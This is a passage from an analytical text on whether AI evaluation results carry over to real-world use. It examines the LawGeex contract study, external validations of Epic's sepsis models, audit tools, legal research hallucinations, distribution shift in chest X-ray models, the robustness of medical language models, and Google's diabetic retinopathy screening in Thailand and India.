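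### Five contracts

LawGeex's study had a more suitable reference standard. The task was to find particular issues in non-disclosure agreements, and experienced lawyers can check fairly directly whether a contract contains a given clause. Legal Futures' *AI beats average legal mind but not best-performing lawyers* reports that senior academic lawyers wrote the model answers.

LawGeex ran and published the study itself. Christopher Ray, whom the company describes as an independent lawyer, administered the test and marked the answers. The 20 lawyers had four hours to annotate the five agreements using a set of clause definitions that covered 30 issues, according to Artificial Lawyer's *LawGeex Hits 94% Accuracy in NDA Review vs 85% for Human Lawyers*. Ray counted the issues that each participant found, missed or wrongly flagged, and combined the counts into the F-measure.

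This score does not count passages that a reviewer correctly left unflagged. Suppose the five agreements contained 100 of the listed issues in all. A reviewer who found 94, missed six and raised six false alarms would score 94%. Finding one more issue and raising one fewer false alarm would bring the score to 95%.

LawGeex said that the best lawyer matched its software at 94%, while Legal Futures reported that the two best lawyers each scored 95% and beat it. The two figures might come from different ways of averaging across the agreements. On either account, at least one lawyer did as well as the software, so LawGeex's announcement that AI had "overtaken lawyers" is true only of the average lawyer in the test.

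The software's lead over that average, 94% to 85%, is less likely to be luck. With 30 issues and five agreements, there were at most 150 chances to find an issue. If these were independent, a score of 94% would have a margin of error of about four points. But the clauses in one agreement share a drafter and a style, so the sample is closer to five than to 150 for predicting how the software would do on other companies' agreements. Performance also varied by document. The software found every issue in one agreement, and one lawyer found only 55% of the issues in another.

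Ken Adams, a specialist in contract drafting, objected in Adams Drafting's *Automated Review of Contracts* that the study's issues were very broad. One was whether the agreement contained a no-soliciting provision, but a company also needs to know what the provision covers, for example whether it bans hiring the other side's staff or only approaching them. Adams also thought the study showed lawyers at their worst, because a careful company would give its reviewers a checklist. The clause definitions may have partly served as one. Adams now works for LegalSifter, a LawGeex competitor, but that does not affect his point about breadth.

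The study is decent evidence that the software could find familiar clauses in a standard type of contract about as well as a good lawyer. The evidence on speed is stronger, since no plausible choice of five other agreements would have closed a gap between 26 seconds and 92 minutes. The study doesn't support the press release's broader claim about "everyday business contracts", because all five agreements were non-disclosure agreements, which repeat the same issues and are therefore among the easier contracts to automate.

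### Predicting what doctors already suspect

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. Early treatment saves lives, so early warning is useful to hospitals. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. The model calculated a risk score from each patient's records every 15 minutes.

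Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations and found an AUC of 0.63. About 7% of the patients developed sepsis. At the alert threshold they examined, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%.

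The table applies those figures to 1,000 admissions, 70 of them with sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 88% for the second version of Epic's model at a hospital in Oregon. The last column repeats the calculation with those results.

| Per 1,000 admissions, 7% with sepsis | Version 1, Michigan | Version 2, Oregon |
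| --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis cases caught | 23 | 42 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 47 | 28 |
| False alerts | 158 | 112 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 13% | 27% |

With the first version, staff would have had to check about eight patients for each case caught. Even this figure overstates the model's usefulness, because doctors had already recognised many of those cases. In the Michigan study, only 7% of the patients with sepsis, or about five of the 70, both triggered an alert and had not received antibiotics promptly.

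Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model, which a hospital needs to do before switching it on. This is a fair point about the alert threshold, which each hospital can choose, but it does much less to explain the low AUC.

Part of the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's may come from the definition of sepsis. No single test can establish who has it, so researchers identify cases by applying rules to hospital records, and the rules differ. Wong and colleagues list comparison with non-clinical labels as one likely reason Epic's own results for the first version looked better than outside ones.

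In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of definition matters. They ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts in 2024 and scored the same predictions against three definitions.

| Definition | Main purpose | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
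| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

A vendor and a critic could each quote one of these AUCs accurately and seem to describe different products. The mix of patients matters even more. Emergency departments sent the patient home in 68% of the visits, and most such patients are easy to rank as low risk. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was only 0.75.

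More seriously, the model could use doctors' suspicions as evidence, because its first version included antibiotics among its predictors. Doctors give antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so a high score after the first dose may only reflect what they already suspected. The score still counts as a correct prediction if the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis an hour later.

The reference standard makes this worse because it depends partly on treatment. To apply Sepsis-3, Wong and colleagues looked for a laboratory culture and at least two doses of antibiotics close together, plus signs of organ damage. If every doctor overlooked a patient's infection, that patient might never count as a case, and a model that detected the infection would be marked as giving a false alarm.

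Researchers can test for this by discarding all scores recorded after doctors start to act. The results for the second version are mixed. When Wong and colleagues used only the scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, which doctors often request when they suspect sepsis, the AUC fell by no more than about 0.03. For Sepsis-3, Dutta and colleagues found that the AUC did not fall when they cut off the scores at the first antibiotic or blood culture order, but fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they cut them off at the first lactate order. Precision also rose with the lactate cutoff, which suggests that the remaining patients were sicker and harder to rank, so the influence of doctors' suspicion on the scores probably explains only part of that drop.

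*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version of the sepsis prediction model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released the second version in 2022. Unlike the first, it combines many small decision trees, and hospitals train it on their own patients' data. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions at four health systems, and the second did better at all of them, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Epic's internal figures had been 0.83 to 0.86, so this time outside researchers broadly confirmed the developer's claim.

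The table still somewhat overstates the improvement. The two columns come from different hospitals, with different thresholds and definitions. On Epic's recommendation, the researchers also excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 15% of all sepsis cases in Oregon. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about half of the cases instead of 60%.

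The share of correct alerts is much lower if one counts scores instead of patients. The Oregon figure of about one in four counts an alert as correct if the flagged patient develops sepsis at any later point in the stay. Only about one score in 60 was followed by sepsis within four hours. The second figure is probably more useful to a nurse deciding whether to call a doctor immediately.

### Audit tools without a published test

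In accounting, there was often no test of the claimed ability. KPMG and IBM gave no results when they announced their agreement in March 2016. They described auditors teaching Watson to analyse much larger volumes of a company's financial information, so that audit teams could find anomalies sooner and decide whether to investigate.

KPMG's later brochure and the UK regulator's 2020 review both described AI in audits as largely still to come, so Watson had probably not become part of ordinary British audits by then. It is unclear whether the technology failed, KPMG used it in a few audits elsewhere, or the firm switched to other suppliers.

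The *Thematic Review* (2025) by the FRC, the UK audit regulator, examined how the country's six largest audit firms approve automated tools for use in audits. All six tested whether a tool worked as intended, for example by comparing its output with the expected output. Most also ran pilots, but only two recorded a tool's limitations in their approval documents.

None of the six firms formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. They mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, usually for licensing purposes, and only one reported use against targets. The firms gave these answers in 2024, eight years after KPMG's announcement, and said they wanted to develop better measures. By then some were using machine learning to pick out unusual transactions.

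A tool can pass all the firms' checks without helping anyone find a misstatement. For example, a tester can confirm that a program lists every payment above £10,000 made at a weekend, as intended. But the claim that technology improves audits depends on whether such payments are a good place to look for fraud, which this test does not show.

Audit firms have difficulty validating their tools because auditing lacks a good reference standard. A panel of ophthalmologists can grade a photograph again, but nobody knows how many errors remain in accounts that auditors have approved. Firms could plant known errors in old accounts, or run a new tool on the accounts of companies whose frauds later came to light. Either test would cover only some kinds of error but would be much more informative than a count of users.

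### Legal research without invented citations

By 2024, claims about legal AI had shifted from finding clauses to answering questions. Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they fluently state falsehoods, including citations to court cases that don't exist. Legal publishers said they had dealt with this by having the software retrieve real documents first and write its answer from them. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations.

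Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested AI legal research tools in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They wrote about 200 questions, including some that rested on a false premise, and registered their plan before running the test. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. GPT-4, a general-purpose model without access to a legal database, hallucinated on 43%.

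Retrieval evidently reduced the problem but did not remove it. LexisNexis could reply that it had promised only that its links would lead to real documents. That promise is compatible with the Stanford result, since a real case can be cited for a point the court never decided. But many lawyers would have understood the promise as a much stronger one, and a lawyer relying on what was actually promised would still have to read every case.

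Thomson Reuters said its own tests had found about 90% accuracy for the Westlaw tool. Part of the difference may come from the questions, because the Stanford researchers deliberately included difficult ones. Their error rates are therefore probably higher than a lawyer would see in a normal week. Thomson Reuters did not publish its questions and answers in a form that would let outsiders compare the two sets of results.

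These products have changed a great deal since 2024, so the Stanford percentages are a poor guide to current versions. In October 2025, the benchmarking company Vals AI published a newer test of legal research, in which three specialist products and ChatGPT all scored higher than a comparison group of lawyers. Vals did not test the LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters tools, so its results do not show how much those companies have reduced the errors the Stanford group found.

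## Distribution shift between test and use

Even a test that measures the right ability covers only some cases, and a buyer wants to know how the system will do on others. The second premise in the argument from test to use is that the score carries over to those other cases. A common reason it doesn't is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was built or tested on and the cases it is used on.

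### Three ways the cases can change

Let x be the system's input, such as an X-ray, a contract or a ledger entry, and y the correct answer, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". P(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs, P(y) how common each answer is, and P(y|x) how likely each answer is for a given input. Any of these distributions can differ between test and use.

| What changes | Medicine | Law | Accounting |
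| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs, P(x) | A hospital buys a new make of scanner | A tool built on typed contracts receives scans with handwritten changes | A client moves to different bookkeeping software |
| Frequency, P(y) | A third of the test patients are ill, but only 3% of the clinic's are | 30% of the test documents are relevant, but only 1% in the next lawsuit | Half the test entries are known frauds, but almost none in an ordinary ledger |
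| Relation, P(y\|x) | A new guideline lowers the blood pressure that calls for treatment | A court rules that a common clause is unenforceable | A new tax rule ends the deduction for client meals |

When only the inputs change, the right answer for each image stays the same, but the model may have learned from few images like it. The Toronto kidney model, which failed when its input images changed from JPEG to PNG, is a clear example.

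When only the frequency changes, sick patients look as they always did, and so do healthy ones, but the mix is different. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC then stay the same, while positive predictive value can move a great deal. (Strictly, a change in P(y) also alters P(y|x), by Bayes' theorem. A changed relation here means that the rule linking x to y has itself changed.)

When the relation between inputs and correct answers changes, an answer that used to be right becomes wrong. The mismatch between Watson for Oncology's recommendations and Chinese drug approvals was a geographical version of this problem.

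Real shifts are usually mixtures. A hospital with a different scanner probably has different patients too.

### The arithmetic of a changed frequency

The effect of frequency is the easiest to calculate:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Take a system whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

| Per 1,000 cases | 30% positive | 3% positive |
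| --- | --- | --- |
| True cases | 300 | 30 |
| True cases flagged | 270 | 27 |
| Non-cases flagged | 70 | 97 |
| Positive predictive value | 79% | 22% |

The system is equally good in both columns, but the second population has far fewer true cases and more healthy people to flag by mistake.

Researchers have good reason to enrich a test set with positive cases, because at a prevalence of 3% experts would have to label 10,000 cases to find 300 positive ones. But enrichment also raises the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, so the test result overstates what the value would be where positive cases are rarer. *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* reports a positive predictive value of 94% on a test set in which about 66% of the X-rays were abnormal. With the same sensitivity (87%) and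 specificity (90%), the value would be about 22% if 3.3% were abnormal.

Prevalence is typically that low for some hospital problems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that 3.3% of 31,951 hospitalisations involved sepsis, and that the second version of Epic's model had a positive predictive value of 14.5% despite an AUC of 0.86. Auditors looking for fraud face worse odds. If one ledger entry in a thousand were fraudulent, a tool with 90% sensitivity and specificity would raise about 112 alerts for each fraudulent entry it caught.

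A buyer who knows the local prevalence can correct for this with a simple formula. No such formula exists for changes in the inputs or the relation, so someone has to measure their effect.

### A network that could recognise the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured distribution shift in chest X-rays. They used 158,323 images: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

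The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. No patient from these two hospitals appeared in both the training and the test images, and the researchers used the Indiana images only for testing.

| Trained on | AUC, NIH | AUC, Mount Sinai | AUC, both pooled | AUC, Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
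| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai networks each did significantly worse at the other hospital than at their own. Neither had a statistically significant drop in Indiana, but the study had only 39 pneumonia cases there and could easily have missed a drop.

The network trained on both hospitals' images had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled images, much higher than on either hospital's images alone. This is possible because AUC depends on comparing pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from the NIH. So in nearly three-quarters of the pairs, the patient with pneumonia was from Mount Sinai and the other was from the NIH, and a network could rank them correctly just by recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the X-rays and used only each hospital's pneumonia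 rate had an AUC of 0.861.

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network only to recognise which hospital an image came from. It was wrong on 14 of 30,450 test images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but most small regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its source without the token.

A neural network identified, without error, whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The two departments used different makes of scanner, and the system stored one make's images with the colours inverted. The researchers discovered this only afterwards, when they looked through the images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so even a network built for a single hospital could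 use the department where an X-ray was taken to help predict pneumonia.

This evidence does not prove that the pneumonia networks used the shortcut. To test this, Zech and colleagues built five data sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied how the cases were split between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the AUC was 0.739 on their test images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When 9.9% of Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of NIH patients had pneumonia, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals' images and fell to 0.641 on Indiana's. This is the most convincing part of the study because only the imbalance was supposed to differ. A developer who saw only the internal scores would have chosen the network that performed worst in Indiana.

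Pooling data from several hospitals may still be a good idea. The network trained on data from both hospitals had the highest AUC in Indiana, although the sample is too small to be sure that it was better. It would be a mistake to advertise that network's AUC of 0.931, which was measured on data from the same two hospitals it was trained on.

### Overfitting and poor labels

Overfitting can't explain the fall from 0.931 to 0.815. An overfitted model has learned accidents of its training examples, so it does worse on new patients even at the same hospital. Zech and colleagues scored every network on patients it had not seen, and they stopped training when results on a separate set of images stopped improving. Distribution shift also needs a different remedy from overfitting, because more testing at the same two hospitals would only have confirmed the misleading figure.

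A poor reference standard is harder to rule out. Mount Sinai's labels counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser criterion than the other two sites used. Some of the difference between hospitals may therefore come from the labels.

Labels can also make a model look better on outside data. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO’s standardized methodology* reports AUCs that were 5–11% higher on outside images than on the project's own. The researchers concluded that this was because the outside set had more images on which human readers agreed. Dutta and colleagues got three different AUCs from the same predictions on the same patients by using three definitions of sepsis, so distribution shift did not cause the differences.

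Researchers can separate these explanations by first testing the model on held-back patients from its home hospital, which exposes overfitting, and then labeling both hospitals' cases by the same rules. Any remaining gap is probably due to distribution shift.

### One sepsis model in nine hospitals

Shift also affects products that hospitals already use. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons and colleagues, 2023) compared how the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which had already done poorly in Michigan, performed in nine hospitals of one network. The study used more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. Patel, Crusco and colleagues obtained the results for each hospital from the researchers for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026).

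| Hospital | Encounters | Sepsis rate | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |

Epic's model scored below 0.76, the bottom of the range the company had reported, at all nine hospitals. At the largest hospital, it was barely better than guessing.

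The Epic sepsis model performed worse at hospitals where sepsis, multiple illnesses and cancer were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from the other conditions of very sick patients. That is consistent with the lower AUC, because a difference in the frequency of sepsis alone would not have changed it. The patients with sepsis, the patients without it, or both must also have differed between hospitals.

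But the pattern depends heavily on hospitals A and B. Among the other seven, the AUC has little relation to the sepsis rate. Nine hospitals are also too few to separate the effects of sepsis, cancer and other illness, which tend to occur together in large referral hospitals.

A model can perform nearly as well elsewhere as in its developer's tests. Patel and colleagues also pooled outside tests of Epic's Deterioration Index, a model that predicts which patients will need intensive care or die. Its AUC was 0.79, against 0.80 in Epic's own tests. The AUC of Epic's end-of-life model fell from 0.89 to 0.76. Nobody could have known from the internal scores which model would hold up.

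### Do general-purpose models escape?

One reply is that these are failures of small, specialised models. A large language model has trained on textbooks, research papers and a vast amount of ordinary writing, so few inputs should be entirely new to it.

Broad training solves at most part of the problem. When a condition is rarer, a larger share of positive results are false, and broad training doesn't change that. Nor can a model trained last year apply this year's tax rule unless someone supplies the text. Broad training is most likely to help when the inputs change, and researchers have tested this by altering medical exam questions.

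In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of multiple-choice medical questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) made nearly the same change to 100 MedQA questions to test newer models.

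| Model | Study | Correct, original | Correct, altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Bedi and colleagues | 93% | 84% |
| o3-mini | Bedi and colleagues | 96% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Bedi and colleagues | 88% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Bedi and colleagues | 93% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | Bedi and colleagues | 85% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Bedi and colleagues | 81% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Afrasyab | 92% | 82% |
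| GPT-5.5 | Afrasyab | 94% | 88% |
| Grok 4.3 | Afrasyab | 96% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Afrasyab | 96% | 94% |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would have kept its score, because the medicine had not changed. That is a lot to infer from this test. Picking the best of several options is easier than rejecting all of them, and a competent but unsure doctor might also do worse on the altered version, but the study had no human comparison group. *LANTERN* (2026) tested small open models on general benchmarks and found that the same substitution was the most damaging of its changes to answer options, so the weakness isn't specific to medicine.

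The newer models lost 2 to 10 percentage points, compared with 9 to 38 for the older ones. Part of the improvement may come from Afrasyab's warning to the models that the answer might not be listed. However, the clinician in the earlier study accepted only 68 of 100 altered questions. If many of Afrasyab's questions had a second defensible answer, some apparent errors were reasonable choices. Shuffling the options made almost no difference to three of the four models, and GPT-5.5 gained four points. But on a second question set, MedMCQA, the models still chose a wrong option 25% to 41% of the time when the right one was missing.

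*The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), a Microsoft Research study, found that an earlier generation of models often changed their answers after trivial edits to the prompt. Current models cope with such superficial changes much better, but other changes remain more serious. MedQA questions list four possible answers, which a doctor seeing a patient doesn't have. *Green Shielding* (2026) found that hiding these options cut accuracy by 22.2 points for GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old model. Accuracy on medical questions also varied by language in *HealMed* (2026), from 73% to 96% across nine languages for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 83% to 96% for Claude Opus 4.8.

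False information caused the largest drop in accuracy. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 model configurations on 10,932 medical questions, each with one misleading sentence added in support of a wrong option. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. GPT-5.4 changed 36% of its originally correct answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had done slightly better on the unaltered questions, changed 65%. False claims attributed to an authority, such as a guideline, had the largest effect.

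This is a harsher test than ordinary use, because the mistakes in real medical records are seldom written to support a particular wrong answer. When the prompt also contained a true statement supporting the right option, along with false ones for all the others, average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as on the clean questions. Reviewers thought the original answer was still correct in only 84% of the altered items they checked, so some changes of answer were probably justified, but the drop is still large after a generous allowance for those.

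Scores on the standard questions can't show whether the latest models now do as well on altered questions as on the originals. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5 correctly answered 94% to 95% of 1,273 unaltered questions. Several of the models that did worse on altered questions had scored about as high on the originals.

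### What testing at each site can fix

The obvious remedy is for each hospital or firm to test a system on its own cases before relying on it. The buyer can then measure whether the system's score carries over instead of guessing. Local testing can also expose basic technical faults, such as the wrong image format, and show how many false alarms to expect.

A local test also lets the buyer set the alert threshold. When Wong and colleagues tested the second, locally tuned version of Epic's sepsis model, the threshold for catching 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

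Even after the thresholds were tuned, 13% of alerts were correct in Michigan, compared with 25% at Emory. The model also had a gap in the first hour, before a blood count is available. About 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan fell within that gap, twice the share in Oregon. A hospital can find such a gap by testing, but it needs faster blood tests or a different model to close it.

A single test per hospital may also miss differences between departments. In the silent trial by Dutta and colleagues, the AUC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* found a related pattern in a single hospital: 95% of the clinical variables examined had a statistically significant link to sepsis in the emergency department,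 but only 38% did in intensive care. The AUCs are better evidence, because significance depends on the number of patients as well as the strength of the link.

Splitting the data by department leaves fewer cases in each group, which is a serious problem for small hospitals. With Indiana's 39 pneumonia cases, the 95% confidence interval for the NIH network's AUC ran from 0.64 to 0.81, a range that covers both poor and fairly good performance.

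Some shortcuts work at every hospital, so local tests on old records do not reveal them. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network can learn to detect the tube, score well in these tests and then miss the untreated patients in the emergency department who most need a diagnosis. Tests on stored images can also leave out cases that the system will not process, such as the unreadable eye photographs that Google's retina system rejected in Thai clinics.

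Local results also go out of date. Dutta and colleagues saw no decline over about five and a half months, which is reassuring, but the period was short. Staff responses to alerts may also change the evidence. Wong and colleagues point out that an alert can prompt staff to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a sepsis label, which makes the alert look correct.

Local testing is probably hardest for auditors. A hospital can test a model once and use it on thousands of broadly similar patients, but each new audit client has its own ledger, software and habits. Auditors would need many known errors in a client's accounts to test a tool properly for that client, and few clients could supply them.

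## Fit between the tested task and the work

A system can stay accurate at a new site and still be of little use there. The third premise is that the tested task matters to the whole job and that people do the job better with the system than without it. Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy is a good case for examining both claims, because researchers tested it on stored photographs, then studied it in working clinics and published what went wrong.

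### Google's eye-disease system

The AUC of 0.991 that Gulshan and colleagues reported in 2016 applies only to fully gradable photographs, meaning those clear enough for ophthalmologists to judge. About 12% of the images in their main test set were not fully gradable, nor were three of the 1,748 French images. Leaving these out of a test of diagnosis is reasonable, since a blurred photograph has no reliable right answer. In a clinic, though, someone still has to retake the photograph, widen the pupils with eye drops or send the patient to a specialist, and the AUC did not measure that part of the job.

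Thailand looked like a good place to use the system. It had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 1,500 ophthalmologists, half of them in Bangkok. The health ministry wanted to screen at least 60% of diabetic patients in each region but had never reached 50%, partly because it lacked trained people to grade the photographs. In *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2018) tested a later version of the network on 25,326 stored images from the national screening programme. They compared it with 13 graders from the programme, who were ophthalmologists, nurses or technicians.

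The network's sensitivity was 97%, compared with 74% for the graders, and its specificity was 96%, compared with 98%. The graders' sensitivity ranged from 41% to 95% across regions, so a patient's chance of a correct referral depended heavily on where they lived.

The reference standard slightly overstated the accuracy of both the network and the grader. Where the two agreed, the researchers mostly accepted the shared grade as correct, so mistakes that both made went uncounted. Specialists who checked a sample of these grades confirmed about 96% of them, and the remaining errors could hardly explain a gap of 23 percentage points in sensitivity. The more important limitation, as in 2016, is that the researchers excluded images that the network or the grader rated ungradable, which here were 4,595 of 29,943, or 15%.

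Google then put the system into clinics. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues visited 11 Thai clinics over eight months to observe and interview nurses. Before the system arrived, a nurse photographed each patient's eyes and emailed the normal-looking images, in batches covering several weeks, to an ophthalmologist, who usually replied within one or two weeks. Nurses could often see that an eye was abnormal but not how severe the disease was. Some wanted the system to back them up with doctors who dismissed their readings ("They don't believe us," one said), and others hoped it would teach them to grade images.

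The system could in principle return a result in under ten minutes, but MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had set it to refuse photographs below a certain quality to protect its accuracy on the rest. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting. They sometimes spent time retaking or editing rejected images in which they could see no sign of disease.

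Under the study's original rules, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. The software also ran on remote servers, so a slow internet connection held up the whole queue. At one clinic where patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., a nurse said that "for the first two hours we could only screen 10 patients".

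By a rough calculation, rejected photographs could account for about two-thirds of a clinic's referrals. Suppose a clinic takes one photograph of each of 100 patients and the system rejects 21. If 10% of the other 79 patients have referable disease, the sensitivity and specificity from the stored Thai images imply about 11 referrals for suspected disease. With automatic referral of rejected images, the clinic would send 32 patients to a specialist, including 21 with poor photographs, to whom the published accuracy does not apply.

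When the system worked, it also helped the clinics, because nurses could identify a positive result immediately and refer the patient sooner. Emma Beede, the Google researcher who led the study, described one nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool. Patients cared more about how the visit went than about whether a person or a machine read their images.

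### Which obstacles Google solved

Automatic referral was the easiest problem to fix. Beede (2020) writes in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team changed the study's rules so that eye specialists first reviewed each rejected image alongside the patient's records. This reduced unnecessary travel and missed work without changing the network. But it also gave specialists more images to read, and the system was being used because there were too few specialists.

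Michael Abramoff, an ophthalmologist whose company makes the rival eye-screening product IDx-DR, told MIT Technology Review that doctors disagree all the time. He said an AI system therefore has to fit into a process where people discuss uncertain cases instead of simply rejecting them.

Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, screened 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. They were not testing the repaired system, because data collection ended before Beede's team published its field study. Beede's team had worked alongside a prospective study of the system's accuracy, probably this one.

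The sites referred 31.5% of patients, for suspected disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight. For vision-threatening disease, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked every image as a safety measure. Specificity was about 95% for both. This is strong evidence that accuracy was not the main problem, because the system was about as accurate as specialists in the same kind of clinic where nurses had found it frustrating.

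Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, wrote that the advantages for care were still "implied but unproven". They wanted evidence that immediate results would lead patients to follow up more referrals, and that the system would save graders' time. They also noted that the study's second readers were retina specialists, unlike Thailand's existing graders. Slow connections, camera problems and the lack of shared electronic records still had no validated solutions. Connecting software to records is a common obstacle in rich hospitals too, as MD Anderson's change of records system showed.

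Later evidence supports one of the advantages that Yuan and Lee considered unproven. In 2026 the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine reported that people with diabetes who had AI-supported eye screening were almost twice as likely as a comparison group to attend a specialist follow-up (*AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care*). If that holds elsewhere, a quick result may help patients more than a few extra percentage points of sensitivity.

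The best evidence on current use comes from India, where the Aravind hospital group has used Google's system since 2019. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) report in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* that it has screened more than 600,000 people in the state of Tamil Nadu. They drew a random sample of 4,537 patients from 45 sites and had American ophthalmologists regrade one image per patient. Sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%. The system graded four of the 146 severe cases as moderate, but moderate disease also leads to a referral, so all 146 patients would have been referred. Most of the researchers worked for Google or its partners. The sample included only images on which all three graders eventually agreed, which probably made the results look somewhat better.

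Image quality was a problem even at the Indian sites, where staff took up to three photographs of each eye and used drops to widen the pupils if none was usable. The system classed 947 of the 4,537 images (20.9%) as ungradable, while the ophthalmologists classed 596 that way, so the system must have rejected at least 351 images that the ophthalmologists could read. The rejection rate was 32.5% among patients over 60, more than twice the rate among younger patients.

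Brant and colleagues also report that the sites referred any patient with an ungradable eye, a rule the Thai study had dropped. The rule probably does less harm at Aravind, which is built around eye care. Ophthalmologists review cases by video link at its village vision centres and work on site at its large hospitals, so it could tolerate the same rejection rate that had disrupted the Thai clinics.

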